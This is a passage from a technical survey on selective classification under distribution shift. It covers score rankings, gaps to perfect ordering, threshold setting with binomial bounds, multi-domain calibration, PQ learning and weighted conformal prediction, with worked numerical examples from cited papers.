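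Outlier exposure also made it harder to find errors on corrupted images of known classes. TrustLoRA tries to avoid this conflict by training two small sets of extra weights, one with AugMix and one with outlier exposure, while keeping the original network fixed. It then adds a weighted average of the two sets to the network. An engineer can change the weighting later without retraining, for instance to prioritize new classes.

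This worked well on CIFAR-10, but the results on CIFAR-100 were less clear. Under mild corruption, TrustLoRA had an AURC of 13.0, against 13.9 for a network fully fine-tuned on both objectives at once. At the next level of corruption, the fully fine-tuned network did better, with 14.3 against TrustLoRA's 14.9. TrustLoRA changes the classifier and needs images from outside the classifier's classes, so it is not a post-hoc score. Its results suggest that retraining can help more than choosing among common scores.

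### The gap to a perfect ordering

To compare results across classifiers, it helps to separate the score's failures from the classifier's. Rabanser and Papernot do this by measuring how far a system falls short of a perfect ordering, which would accept every correct label before any wrong one. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, a perfect ordering reaches the ceiling given earlier at every coverage c:

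perfect accuracy = min(1, a / c)

The gap is this value minus the system's actual accuracy at the same coverage. For a fixed classifier, it can be split exactly into two parts:

gap = (perfect accuracy − best achievable accuracy) + ranking error

The best achievable accuracy comes from ordering inputs by q(x), the true probability that the classifier is right about each one. It can be lower than the perfect accuracy because knowing that the classifier has a 90% chance of being right on each of ten images doesn't reveal which ones it will get wrong.

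The earlier example, in which a score gives two kinds of picture the same value, shows how shift can affect each part. Coverage is 50% in both columns.

| | Training domains | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a perfect ordering | 100% | 100% |
| Best achievable accuracy | 94% | 90% |
| Actual accuracy | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Total gap | 8.5 points | 22.5 points |
| Part due to ranking error | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |

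The gap grows by 14 points. A better score could recover only the 10 points that come from worse ranking.

Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap further and give an upper limit for it as a sum of five terms:

1. Label noise, which causes errors even for the best possible classifier.
2. Approximation error, the extra errors a classifier makes because it is not the best possible one.
3. Ranking error.
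4. Statistical noise from testing on a limited number of examples.
5. A remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift.

The sum is an upper limit, so the terms can add up to more than the gap. The formula for approximation error is also flawed, because in a two-class problem it is zero whenever the classifier predicts class 1, even if class 0 is more likely. The description in words is sound, but the formula needs correcting before anyone uses it to assign exact shares of the gap. Shift is not really a separate source of error, since in the example above it acts mostly through the ranking.

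Their experiments support the general picture. On CIFAR-100, larger networks had a smaller gap from a perfect ordering. The gap was larger for images whose labels people disagreed about. Dividing the logits by a temperature made the probabilities more accurate but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap more, because it changed the order of the images. The gap grew on tissue scans from a new hospital, as it did on corrupted photographs.

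The gap averaged over all coverages is the excess AURC, a score's AURC minus that of a perfect ordering. Heng and Soh divide this by the excess AURC of a random ordering. The resulting normalised AURC is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one, so it depends less on the classifier's accuracy.

EVA has a lower AURC than CLIP mostly because it makes fewer errors, rather than because it orders them better. On the four image sets used for both, the best AURC was 3.86 for EVA and 6.43 for CLIP, which is 67% higher. The normalised values were 0.157 and 0.187, a difference of only 19%.

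A score can also work with one classifier and fail with another. On the same four sets, the energy score had an average normalised AURC of 0.57 with EVA but 1.09 with CLIP, which is slightly worse than ordering the images at random.

### When declining a tenth no longer helps

A strong enough shift can remove most of the benefit of declining, at least when the system relies on softmax. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on four collections of satellite and aerial images. They trained a linear classifier on top of each of 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into features), leaving the encoders unchanged. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

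One experiment measured how much accuracy rose when the system declined the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. As the shift grew, the average gain fell to about zero. The gain became slightly negative for one encoder under cloud and for three under sensor noise. In those cases, the system classified the images it declined slightly more accurately than those it kept.

Part of this decline follows from the drop in accuracy itself. If a classifier's accuracy on all images is a, its accuracy at 90% coverage can't exceed a/0.9, so the gain can't exceed a/9. Mean accuracy was 84% on clear images and 15% under the heaviest cloud, so the largest gain that even a perfect score could achieve fell from 9.3 points to 1.7.

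Excess AURC is more informative, but it also depends on accuracy. For a random ordering, it equals −a · ln(a). The table, which gives AURC as a fraction, compares this value with the softmax results under simulated cloud.

| | Clear images | Cloud, level 3 | Cloud, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Excess AURC, softmax | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Excess AURC, random ordering | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
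| Softmax as a share of random | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The last two rows are rough estimates because they use accuracy averaged over encoders and collections. They suggest that softmax confidence became much less useful under heavy cloud but still ranked images better than chance. A stricter threshold might therefore help somewhat even where declining to classify a tenth of the images does not. But with only 15% of the labels correct, a useful region would have to be very small.

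Lehmann and colleagues suggest using information from the features instead of the softmax. In their measurements, about 10% of test images had features that moved more than the median under corruption while the classifier remained over 90% confident in a wrong label. A feature-based score might catch some of these, but a distance score would miss any whose features moved a long way and still ended up close to those of other training images.

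Corruption changed the overall arrangement of features less in encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images than in those pretrained on everyday photos, but accuracy fell about as much in both. Distance from the training data may therefore be a weak sign of error for the satellite and aerial encoders, though Lehmann and colleagues did not test whether distance scores predict errors. They also used synthetic shifts, and real changes of region or sensor may have different effects.

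### Are sketches still unseen for CLIP?

CLIP's web-scale training data almost certainly included sketches, paintings and cartoons, so these styles are not strictly unseen domains for it. Tests on them may overstate how well it would perform on a style missing from its training data.

One way to investigate this is to remove a style from the training data and retrain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that when earlier researchers retrained CLIP using only natural images, its accuracy on shifted test sets fell to about the level of networks trained only on ImageNet. This suggests that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles came from having seen them before.

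Retraining CLIP takes a lot of compute, so Son and colleagues tried to make an existing CLIP model forget the six styles in DomainNet. They added a small classifier, trained to distinguish the features of DomainNet images from those of random noise, and trained CLIP's image encoder to stop the classifier from telling them apart. At the same time, they trained the model on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. As a control, they trained another copy on the captioned images without the forgetting step.

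| Test images | Original CLIP | Control | After forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet paintings | 54.4% | 53.9% | 47.0% |
| DomainNet photos | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| DomainNet quick drawings | 12.1% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |

Accuracy fell most on clip art and sketches, by 14 and 12 points relative to the control. But it also fell by 7 points on DomainNet's ordinary photos and by 3 on ImageNet, so the procedure damaged more than CLIP's knowledge of particular styles. And making pictures look like noise to a network is very different from never showing them to it. The experiment therefore gives only a rough idea of how CLIP would do on an unseen style, and the retraining result is stronger evidence.

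Son and colleagues also fine-tuned the original CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other data sets. They checked whether a data set's unfamiliarity predicted how much fine-tuning helped or harmed accuracy. A score based only on the images had almost no correlation with the change in accuracy (−0.10). A score based on how well ImageNet's class names fitted the images had a stronger correlation (−0.61), and the average of the two scores had the strongest (−0.76). For a model like CLIP, the appearance of the images may be a poor predictor of where fine-tuning will harm accuracy. However, these correlations are across whole data sets, so they don't show how well either score would identify errors within one.

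Son and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence scores, so their results don't show whether competence regions also get worse when a style is truly new. Heng and Soh partly addressed this by repeating their image tests with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. Their scores again did best, so their advantage doesn't seem to depend on web-scale training. The low error rates with CLIP might still depend on it, and an engineer with a new kind of medical scanner can't assume that CLIP was trained on similar images.

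## Setting the threshold before the new domain is seen

A score can rank the images of a new domain well and still be of little use if the threshold is in the wrong place. The engineer has to set the threshold without seeing the new domain's accuracy curve. Data from the training domains lets the engineer control either the share of inputs from those domains that the system rejects or the error rate on those it accepts, but either can change in the new domain.

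### A quantile of the scores

Setting the threshold α95 requires only the scores of held-out images from the training domains, not their labels. With 1,000 of these images, the threshold will usually accept between 93.6% and 96.4% of later images from the same domains, because of chance variation in the sample.

The quantile has no connection to accuracy, so even a network that labels only 70% of familiar images correctly rejects just 5% of them.

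The rejection rate can also change in a new domain. Suppose the scores in the training domains follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which puts α95 at 1.64 above the mean. If the new domain raises every score by 1, coverage falls to 74%, and if it raises them by 2, coverage falls to 36%. If the scores don't change, coverage remains 95% regardless of how many labels are wrong.

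*CHASE* (2026) reports this effect in a simulator. A threshold set to accept 80% of cases under one set of conditions accepts a different share under conditions absent from training, because the scale or spread of the scores changes. For this reason, the paper does not use accuracy at the transferred threshold to formally compare methods.

### A learned error probability

Müller and colleagues also tried a threshold that takes accuracy into account. They used labelled data from the training domains to estimate how often the classifier is wrong at each value of the score:

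s̃(x) = P(wrong | score of x, training domains)

A neural network converts each image's score into an estimated error probability. Its design prevents the output from falling as the score rises, so the conversion never reverses the order of two images. Scores higher than any in the training domains also can't receive a lower estimate than the scores seen there. The system accepts an image if its estimated error probability is at most 1 − A_ID, where A_ID is the accuracy on the training domains.

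This rule is much stricter than it may look, as an example with three groups of familiar images shows.

| Score | Share of familiar images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 2% |
| Middle | 30% | 8% |
| High | 10% | 30% |

The rule compares the error rate at each score with the overall error rate of 6.6%, an average that includes the worst images, so the system accepts only images with low scores. It rejects 40% of the images from the training domains, and accuracy on the rest is 98%, compared with 93.4% if it accepted everything. This strictness leaves a margin for the new domain, where the error rate of the accepted images could triple from 2% to 6% and accuracy would still be above 93.4%.

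In Müller and colleagues' experiments, this reserve was usually large enough for ViM but often too small for maximum logit. With ViM, accuracy inside the region reached the level of the training domains in most cases, but coverage was low. Maximum logit accepted more images, but its accuracy often fell short of that level, for example on the camera-trap images of TerraIncognita. ViM also fell short in some domains, and Müller and colleagues call the approach "tentative".

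They infer that the logits don't contain enough information to find a threshold. That may be true, but the logits do contain enough to order images, since maximum logit did about as well as ViM at equal coverage on the same camera-trap images. A stricter limit on maximum logit might therefore have worked too, but it couldn't have been worked out from the training domains, because the error rate at a given logit score was different in the new domain.

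A learned conversion from confidence to probability can transfer badly to a new dataset. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function, to convert a language model's confidence into a probability of being correct. With the conversion fitted on the question set TriviaQA and a required probability of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions in another set, PopQA, and did worse under the paper's scoring rule than a system that never answers. The outcome depended on which of the two sets supplied the labels used to fit the conversion.

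### A margin for bad luck

Engineers often choose the loosest threshold at which the error rate on accepted held-out images stays below a target. This search tends to pick thresholds that happen to look good on that sample. Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated this search in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, using 200 labelled examples and a target of 5%. On fresh data from the same source, the error rate exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were overall.

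Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, add a margin for this kind of bad luck. Suppose a threshold accepts n labelled images, of which the classifier gets k wrong. Their upper bound on the true error rate is the value b that solves

P(at most k errors in n images, if the true error rate is b) = δ

The user chooses δ, the tolerated probability that the sample was lucky enough to make the bound too low. If there are no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ, so

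b = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With 300 accepted images, no errors and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1%. One error raises it to about 1.6%, and three errors to about 2.6%.

This calculation is valid for a single threshold chosen in advance. To search for a threshold, Geifman and El-Yaniv sort the labelled images by confidence and first place the threshold at the middle image. If the bound for the accepted images is below the target, they accept more images; otherwise they accept fewer. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 images take 13 steps. They use δ/13 in each step, so the probability that any of the 13 bounds is too low is at most δ.

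They tested the procedure on a CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% accuracy, setting δ to 0.001. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. With a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the test images and mislabelled 0.92% of those. But the published bound of 0.99% is too low for that δ. The network mislabelled about 31 of the 3,911 images accepted from the set used to choose the threshold, which gives a bound of about 1.5%. A bound of 0.99% corresponds to a δ of roughly 0.12.

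The quality of the score affects how much labelled data this method requires. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, compared five scores on a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 92.9%. One of them, entropy, measures how evenly the softmax spreads probability over the classes:

entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k

The table gives the share of test images accepted with a target error rate of 5%.

| Score | 250 labelled images | 500 | 1,000 |
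|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance to the centre of the predicted class | none | none | 62.0% |
| Softmax, entropy and distance combined | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Gogulapati divided a δ of 0.05 among 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. At the resulting level, a threshold needs 171 accepted images with no errors to meet the 5% target, or about 220 with one error. With 250 images, the distance score, which ranks errors less well, never produced such a set. With 1,000 images, entropy met the target, and only 2.05% of the accepted test images had wrong labels.

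Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* uses only ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and includes no test under shift. Its results show what is lost by using the binomial bound when the labelled images and later inputs come from the same distribution, which is the bound's main assumption.

### The same thresholds on shifted data

Jaeger and colleagues tested Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure on corrupted images. They used ConfidNet's confidence score on CIFAR-100, set a target error rate of 15%, and tried several values of δ. On uncorrupted test images, the error rate either stayed within the target or exceeded it by a negligible amount. As the corruption grew stronger, error rates began to exceed the target, first at the thresholds set with the least strict δ.

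A stricter δ can compensate for some shift, as they suggest, but only by accident. The margin in the bound allows for chance variation in the labelled sample, so it shrinks as the sample grows. An engineer who collected ten times as many labelled images from the training domains would get a more precise threshold with less room for a shift.

Zhou and Wang measured the effect by testing the same rules with and without a shift. They simulated six groups of data that differed in how common errors were and how well the score separated them. Without the shift, the labelled examples and the test data both came from all six groups. With the shift, the labelled examples came from three groups and the test data from the other three. The target error rate was 10% and δ was 0.1, so at most 10% of trials should have exceeded the target.

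| | Same groups | New groups |
|---|---|---|
| With the binomial bound: trials above the target | 0% | 27% |
| With the binomial bound: average coverage | 64% | 62% |
| Without a bound: trials above the target | 49% | 49% |
| Without a bound: average coverage | 80% | 83% |

Coverage with the bound hardly changed, so a user who monitored only the rejection rate would have noticed nothing. On real data, the effect varied. For a detector of AI-generated images, the share of trials above a 20% target rose from 0% to 6% when the test images came from new generators, still within the tolerated 10%. For a detector that identifies faulty machines by sound, the share above a 40% target rose from at most 2% to between 18% and 26% on three of the four scores tested.

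A threshold can fail in a new domain even if the score orders errors better there. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied networks that detect cars in laser scans of the road. They chose thresholds to limit the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over scans. One threshold, chosen in clear weather for a 10% limit, gave 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. The AUROC for separating wrong detections from correct ones was slightly higher in rain (0.856) than in clear weather (0.844). But wrong detections made up 42% of all detections in rain, compared with 33% in clear weather, and were distributed differently across the scans.

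The contrast was greater between two collections of scans, nuScenes and KITTI, each with its own trained networks. The AUROC was higher on KITTI (0.905) than on nuScenes (0.749), but a threshold chosen on nuScenes let through about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes, because scores on KITTI were lower overall. An engineer who checks only whether the ordering holds after a shift would miss both failures.

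These results come from counting each scan as independent evidence, although consecutive scans from one drive show nearly the same scene. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, 235 of their 240 comparisons were inconclusive. The examples show how a threshold can fail, but the recordings were too few to establish that it would fail on other rainy drives.

### Comparing the training domains

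An engineer with several training domains can test a rule for setting the threshold before deployment by treating each domain in turn as the new one. Suppose the domains are photos, paintings and sketches. The engineer trains a network on the photos and paintings, uses the rule to set a threshold on them, and measures the error rate on the accepted sketches. The engineer then repeats this with the paintings held out, and again with the photos held out. This takes three extra training runs because the network must not train on the held-out style. If the accepted images from any held-out style contain too many errors, the engineer can make the rule stricter until it works for all three styles.

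The engineer should transfer the rule rather than the numerical threshold, because each training run can produce scores on a different scale, as the networks for nuScenes and KITTI did. A rule such as "accept the safest 70% of familiar images" or "accept an estimated error probability below 3%" means the same thing for every network.

A few held-out domains can still be misleading. Zhou and Wang repeatedly held out three of seven image generators and set a threshold with a 20% target on the other four. The threshold never failed when the held-out generators included at most one of the three hardest. It failed in 21% of trials when they included two and in every trial when they included all three. An engineer whose held-out domains are all easy would conclude that the threshold is safe.

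One cautious response is to set a threshold for each training domain separately and use the strictest. In Zhou and Wang's simulation, this reduced the share of trials above the 10% target from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. Part of this drop comes from smaller samples, since each domain has to meet the target using only its own labelled examples. The rest comes from applying the hardest domain's threshold to every domain.

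Wald and colleagues use the differences between domains in a less drastic way. The usual approach pools all the labelled data and fits one isotonic regression z, which turns the classifier's output f into a probability. With data from several domains, the result can be right on average but wrong in each of them. Their robust version instead minimises the error in the worst domain:

z* = argmin over z of max over domains e of (1/N_e) Σ (z(f_i) − y_i)²

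Here N_e is the number of examples from domain e, and y_i is 1 or 0 depending on the true class. On satellite images of land use, accuracy in the worst unseen region was 32.6% without recalibration, 33.1% with the pooled version and 37.2% with the robust one. On tissue scans from an unseen hospital, both versions raised accuracy from 66.7% to 71.2%. Recalibration can change a label, for instance by moving the probability of a tumour across 0.5. Fine-tuning the network to be well calibrated in every training domain gave higher accuracy still, 44.2% on the satellite images and 75.8% on the scans. These systems all accepted every input, so the figures don't show whether a rejection threshold would transfer better.

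### A temperature for each input

Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, adjust the softmax differently for different kinds of input. Their method has three steps:

1. For each training domain, find the temperature that makes the softmax probabilities fit the labels best.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts this temperature from an image's features.
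3. For a new image, predict a temperature, divide the logits by it and apply the softmax.

They measure success with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If a network's average confidence is 10 percentage points higher than its accuracy in every bin, its calibration error is 10%. The table shows the error for a ResNet-50, averaged over unseen domains.

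| Images | Plain softmax | One temperature for all | A temperature for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1, microscope images of cells | 26.2% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| GLDv2, landmarks | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted photographs | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% |

The improvement was small on the landmarks but large on the cell images, where the method learned from four experiments and predicted temperatures for fourteen others. The test on ImageNet-C was comparatively easy because the unseen domains were corruptions of medium strength, while the calibration data included the mildest and the most severe. The method did slightly worse than using a single temperature on some domains, although it helped on more than half of them in every collection.

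Better calibration makes a threshold such as "accept above 90% confidence" more meaningful. It also helps an engineer estimate accuracy in a new domain from unlabelled inputs, because average confidence should then be close to accuracy. In the unseen cell experiments, this estimate was off by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 13.7 for a single temperature. Yu and colleagues did not measure the error rate on accepted images, and the gap near the threshold could be much larger than the average. Because the temperature varies from image to image, the method also changes which images the system accepts first.

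More recent work divides the data by an observable feature of each input. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) groups patients by whether their records are missing the measurement whose availability varies most between hospitals, and calibrates each group separately. This corrects for a new hospital simply having more patients without the measurement. It doesn't help if scores within a group are distributed differently at the new hospital, so the paper has to check its results there empirically.

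### Labels from the new domain

It is difficult to know in advance whether a model's calibration will hold in a new domain, as *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) shows. The paper describes a model that estimates from video frames the probability that a robot completed its task. Chen calibrated the model on validation data and tested it on three sets of videos.

| Test videos | Number | AUROC for success | Calibration error |
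|---|---|---|---|
| Same robot model as in training | 268 | 0.993 | 0.032 |
| Unseen laboratories and robots | 459 | 0.890 | 0.148 |
| Public videos with a clear outcome | 135 | 0.984 | 0.027 |

Calibration error more than quadrupled on the unseen laboratories and robots, but not on the public videos. The public set is easier in one respect, because it leaves out 65 videos whose outcome was unclear to the person who labelled them.

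Whether a model overestimates or underestimates success matters when choosing a threshold. In the unseen laboratories, the robots often succeeded at a higher rate than the model estimated. Its "success" labels were therefore more reliable than its confidence suggested, and its "failure" labels less reliable. A system that accepts both kinds of label at 90% confidence would be too strict with "success" labels and too lenient with "failure" labels. Chen suggests using labelled examples from the new setting to choose a threshold.

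An engineer who only wants to check a threshold that is already in place may need only a modest number of labels. By the binomial bound with δ = 0.05, 59 accepted inputs without an error are enough to show an error rate below 5%. With one error, it takes 93. The engineer should draw these inputs at random from those the system accepts, since labels for rejected inputs give no information about the error rate inside the region. Near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames of one video, don't count as separate inputs. Choosing a new threshold takes more labels, because the engineer has to allow for every threshold tried.

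Labels from the training domain can't always replace labels from the new one. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) tests models that predict the properties of molecules with unfamiliar core structures. For one property, lipophilicity, the prediction intervals contained the true value less often than the 90% target only when the calibration molecules had the same core structures as the training data.

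However, labels from the new domain may not be enough to make a weak system usable. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a threshold could transfer from one set of open-ended questions, NQ Open, to another, TriviaQA. It compared four strategies, which used labels from NQ Open, labels from TriviaQA, reweighted NQ Open labels, and labels from both sets. The system answered no questions under any of them. The paper concludes that the two sets are too different for a threshold to transfer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the strategy that used only TriviaQA labels involved no transfer. The model's confidence may have predicted its errors too poorly for the system to meet the target with the labels available.

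## What can be guaranteed, and under which assumptions

Labelled examples from the training domains can't guarantee anything about an unrestricted new domain, because the accepted answers there could all be right or all be wrong whatever those examples show. Every guarantee therefore needs either an extra assumption or data from the new domain, and most need both.

### Two worlds with the same training data

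Suppose an engineer trains a network on photos, paintings and sketches, fixes its competence region, and then applies it to cartoons. Without an assumption about the correct labels for cartoons, only a region that rejects every cartoon is guaranteed to be safe. The network's label could be correct for every cartoon (world A) or wrong for every cartoon (world B). Photos, paintings and sketches have the same labels in both worlds, so the training data, the network, the scores and the threshold are the same too. The region therefore accepts the same cartoons in both worlds, and the network's accuracy on them is 100% in A and 0% in B.

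Both worlds satisfy the definition of covariate shift, since each picture has one correct label whatever domain it comes from. World B is absurd to anyone who has seen a cartoon dog, but the training labels don't contain the knowledge about drawings needed to rule it out. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) cites a 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues for the general impossibility result.

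Accepting only pictures that could have come from the training domains doesn't solve the problem either. If the network mislabels 1% of the accepted pictures from those domains, a new domain could consist entirely of pictures like that 1%. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) tested this with handwritten letters. They took one misclassified image of each of eight letters, made 3,000 copies of each image with a slight change to a single pixel, and mixed the copies with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network trained to decline doubtful inputs, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters, but it accepted most of the copies and mislabelled them. No region fixed in advance can prevent this if it contains even one error that an adversary can find.

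*Learning When to Stop* (2026) similarly concludes that, for systems that choose a sequence of actions, a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about structure or the option of not acting.

### Unlabelled inputs from the new domain

Goldwasser and colleagues get around the impossibility with unlabelled inputs from the new domain and an assumption about the correct labels. They call their framework PQ learning, where P is the distribution of training inputs and Q that of the new domain. The algorithm returns a classifier h and an accepted set S that, with high probability, meet two limits:

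P-rejection: Pr(x is outside S) ≤ ε, for x from P

Q-error: Pr(x is in S and h(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x from Q

The assumption, called realizability, is that the correct labels follow some rule f from a known class of rules, C. For two-class problems, their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a rule h from C that fits all the labelled training data.
2. Among the rules in C that agree with h on every training input, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most accepted inputs from the new domain.
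3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the new inputs, remove from S every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The true rule f fits the training data, so it is always one of the candidates in step 2. If h accepted and mislabelled more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, f would disagree with h on all of them, and the algorithm would not stop. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so the algorithm runs for fewer than 1/ε rounds.

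An example with numbers on a line shows how this differs from using distance. Suppose the correct label is 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it, and the training points at 3 and 5 are labelled 1 while those at 1 and 8 are labelled 0. The interval could end anywhere between 5 and 8, so the algorithm rejects new inputs near 6 if there are enough of them. It accepts an input at 100, because an interval containing both 5 and 100 would also contain 8. A nearest-neighbour score would rank 6 as safer than 100, because 6 is one unit from the nearest training point and 100 is 92 units away.

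The amount of data needed depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled new ones, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, P-rejection is at most ε* and Q-error at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

A linear classifier on 2,048 features has a VC dimension of 2,049. For a P-rejection of 5% and a Q-error of 10%, the formula requires about 127 million labelled inputs and as many unlabelled ones. Better analysis might reduce the constants, but Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes the sum of the two rates can't shrink faster than √(d/n), so halving the sum takes four times as much data.

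The Q-error limit is weaker than a limit on selective risk, because Q-error is the share of all new inputs that are accepted and misclassified. If the limit is 5% and the system accepts 10% of them, up to half of the accepted answers could be wrong.

Coverage itself has only an indirect guarantee:

rejection on Q ≤ rejection on P + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It is 1 if no cartoon could occur in the training domains, and the system could then reject every cartoon without violating the bound.

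Realizability is also a strong assumption for real labels. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the class is wrong on up to 2% of inputs in each domain, no algorithm can guarantee that P-rejection and Q-error are both below √(0.02/8), or 5%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a method whose error bound grows as the permitted rejection rate shrinks. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of inputs in each domain and the system may reject 10% of training inputs, the bound on Q-error is about 21%.

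### Versions that a computer can run

Step 2 of Rejectron searches a whole class of rules, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm Slice-and-Dice replaces this search with an easier task. It first divides the inputs by the label h gives them. Within each part, it trains classifiers to pick out new inputs while hardly ever picking out training inputs, and rejects whatever they pick out.

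A four-point example shows why it matters to divide the points by the label h gives them. The training inputs are a point u and its opposite, −u, and the new domain adds v and −v. The allowed rules are straight lines through the origin. The labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v, so the system should reject v and −v. But no line through the origin has u and −u on one side and v and −v on the other. Once the algorithm considers only the points that h labels positive, a line can separate the remaining training point from the remaining new one.

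Even this easier task is probably intractable for some basic classes without assumptions about the training inputs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gave the first efficient algorithms for several classes, including linear rules, assuming for example that the training inputs follow a normal distribution. The method repeatedly finds and rejects regions where almost all the inputs come from outside that distribution. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended efficient learning to more classes and greatly reduced the running time for large logical formulas when the training inputs are uniformly random bits. Both papers allow any new domain, but photographs satisfy neither assumption about the training inputs.

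*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in which the engineer can set the competence region before any new input arrives. The correct label must be the sign of w · x for some unknown vector w, and the algorithm must be able to request labels for inputs it chooses. Suppose w and all inputs have length 1, and the algorithm has an estimate ŵ within 0.1 of w. Then ŵ · x and w · x differ by at most 0.1 for every input. If the system accepts only inputs with |ŵ · x| ≥ 0.2, every accepted label is correct in any domain.

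The accepted set here is a competence region whose score is the negative absolute value of a logit. It is safe because the correct labels follow an exact linear rule everywhere, which rules out world B. A network's last layer is also linear, but nothing guarantees that the correct labels of cartoons are a linear function of features learned from photos.

### Known density ratios

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels for each input. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn it into a reject option for two-class problems by answering only when the set contains exactly one label. To decide whether a label y belongs in the set, the method measures how strange the input would be with that label and compares this with n labelled calibration examples:

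v(y) = (1 + number of calibration examples at least as strange) / (n + 1)

It keeps every label for which v(y) is greater than ε. The set then misses the correct label with probability at most ε, provided that the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The error rate on accepted answers can be higher. An empty set always misses the correct label and a set with both labels never does, so if the overall rate is exactly ε,

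error rate on accepted answers = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets

With ε = 5%, no empty sets and one-label sets for half of the inputs, 10% of the accepted answers are wrong.

A domain shift breaks exchangeability. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a covariate shift by giving each input a weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the densities of inputs in the training domains and the new domain:

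v(y) = (w(x) + total weight of calibration examples at least as strange) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration examples)

In the earlier example, the share of easy images falls from 90% to 40%, so each easy image gets a weight of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and each hard image a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If 900 of 1,000 calibration images are easy, the total weight is still 1,000, but the 100 hard images account for 600 of it. By a standard formula for effective sample size, these 1,000 images are worth about 265 images from the new domain.

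The system is less likely to answer as the weight of an input grows. With a total calibration weight of 1,000 and ε = 5%, any input with a weight above about 53 gets a v(y) above 5% for every label, so the system gives no answer. A cartoon that could not occur in the training domains has infinite weight, so the guarantee holds for it only because the system never answers.

An engineer usually has to estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs, for instance by training a second classifier to distinguish the two domains. Without such inputs, an upper limit on the ratio is still useful, and Kalai and Kanade note that much earlier work assumes one. If q(x) ≤ M · p(x) for every input, then

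share accepted and wrong in the new domain ≤ M · share accepted and wrong in the training domains

With M = 5, a share of 1% can grow to at most 5%. This bound applies to an unseen domain if the engineer can justify this M. That might be possible for a hospital with the same scanners and a different mix of patients, but not for a new picture style.

### Nineteen domains for a 5% risk

Another option is to assume that the new domain comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Suppose an engineer fixes the classifier, score and threshold, then measures accuracy inside the region on each of D labelled domains that played no part in choosing them. If the new domain is exchangeable with these D, each of the D + 1 domains is equally likely to have the lowest accuracy, so the new one is worse than all the others with probability at most 1/(D + 1).

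The accuracy on a new domain falls below the k-th lowest accuracy among D calibration domains with probability at most k/(D + 1). With three calibration domains, the risk of falling below the lowest accuracy is therefore at most 25%. Reducing this bound to 5% takes 19 domains, however many images each contains. With 39 domains, the same 5% bound applies to the second-lowest accuracy.

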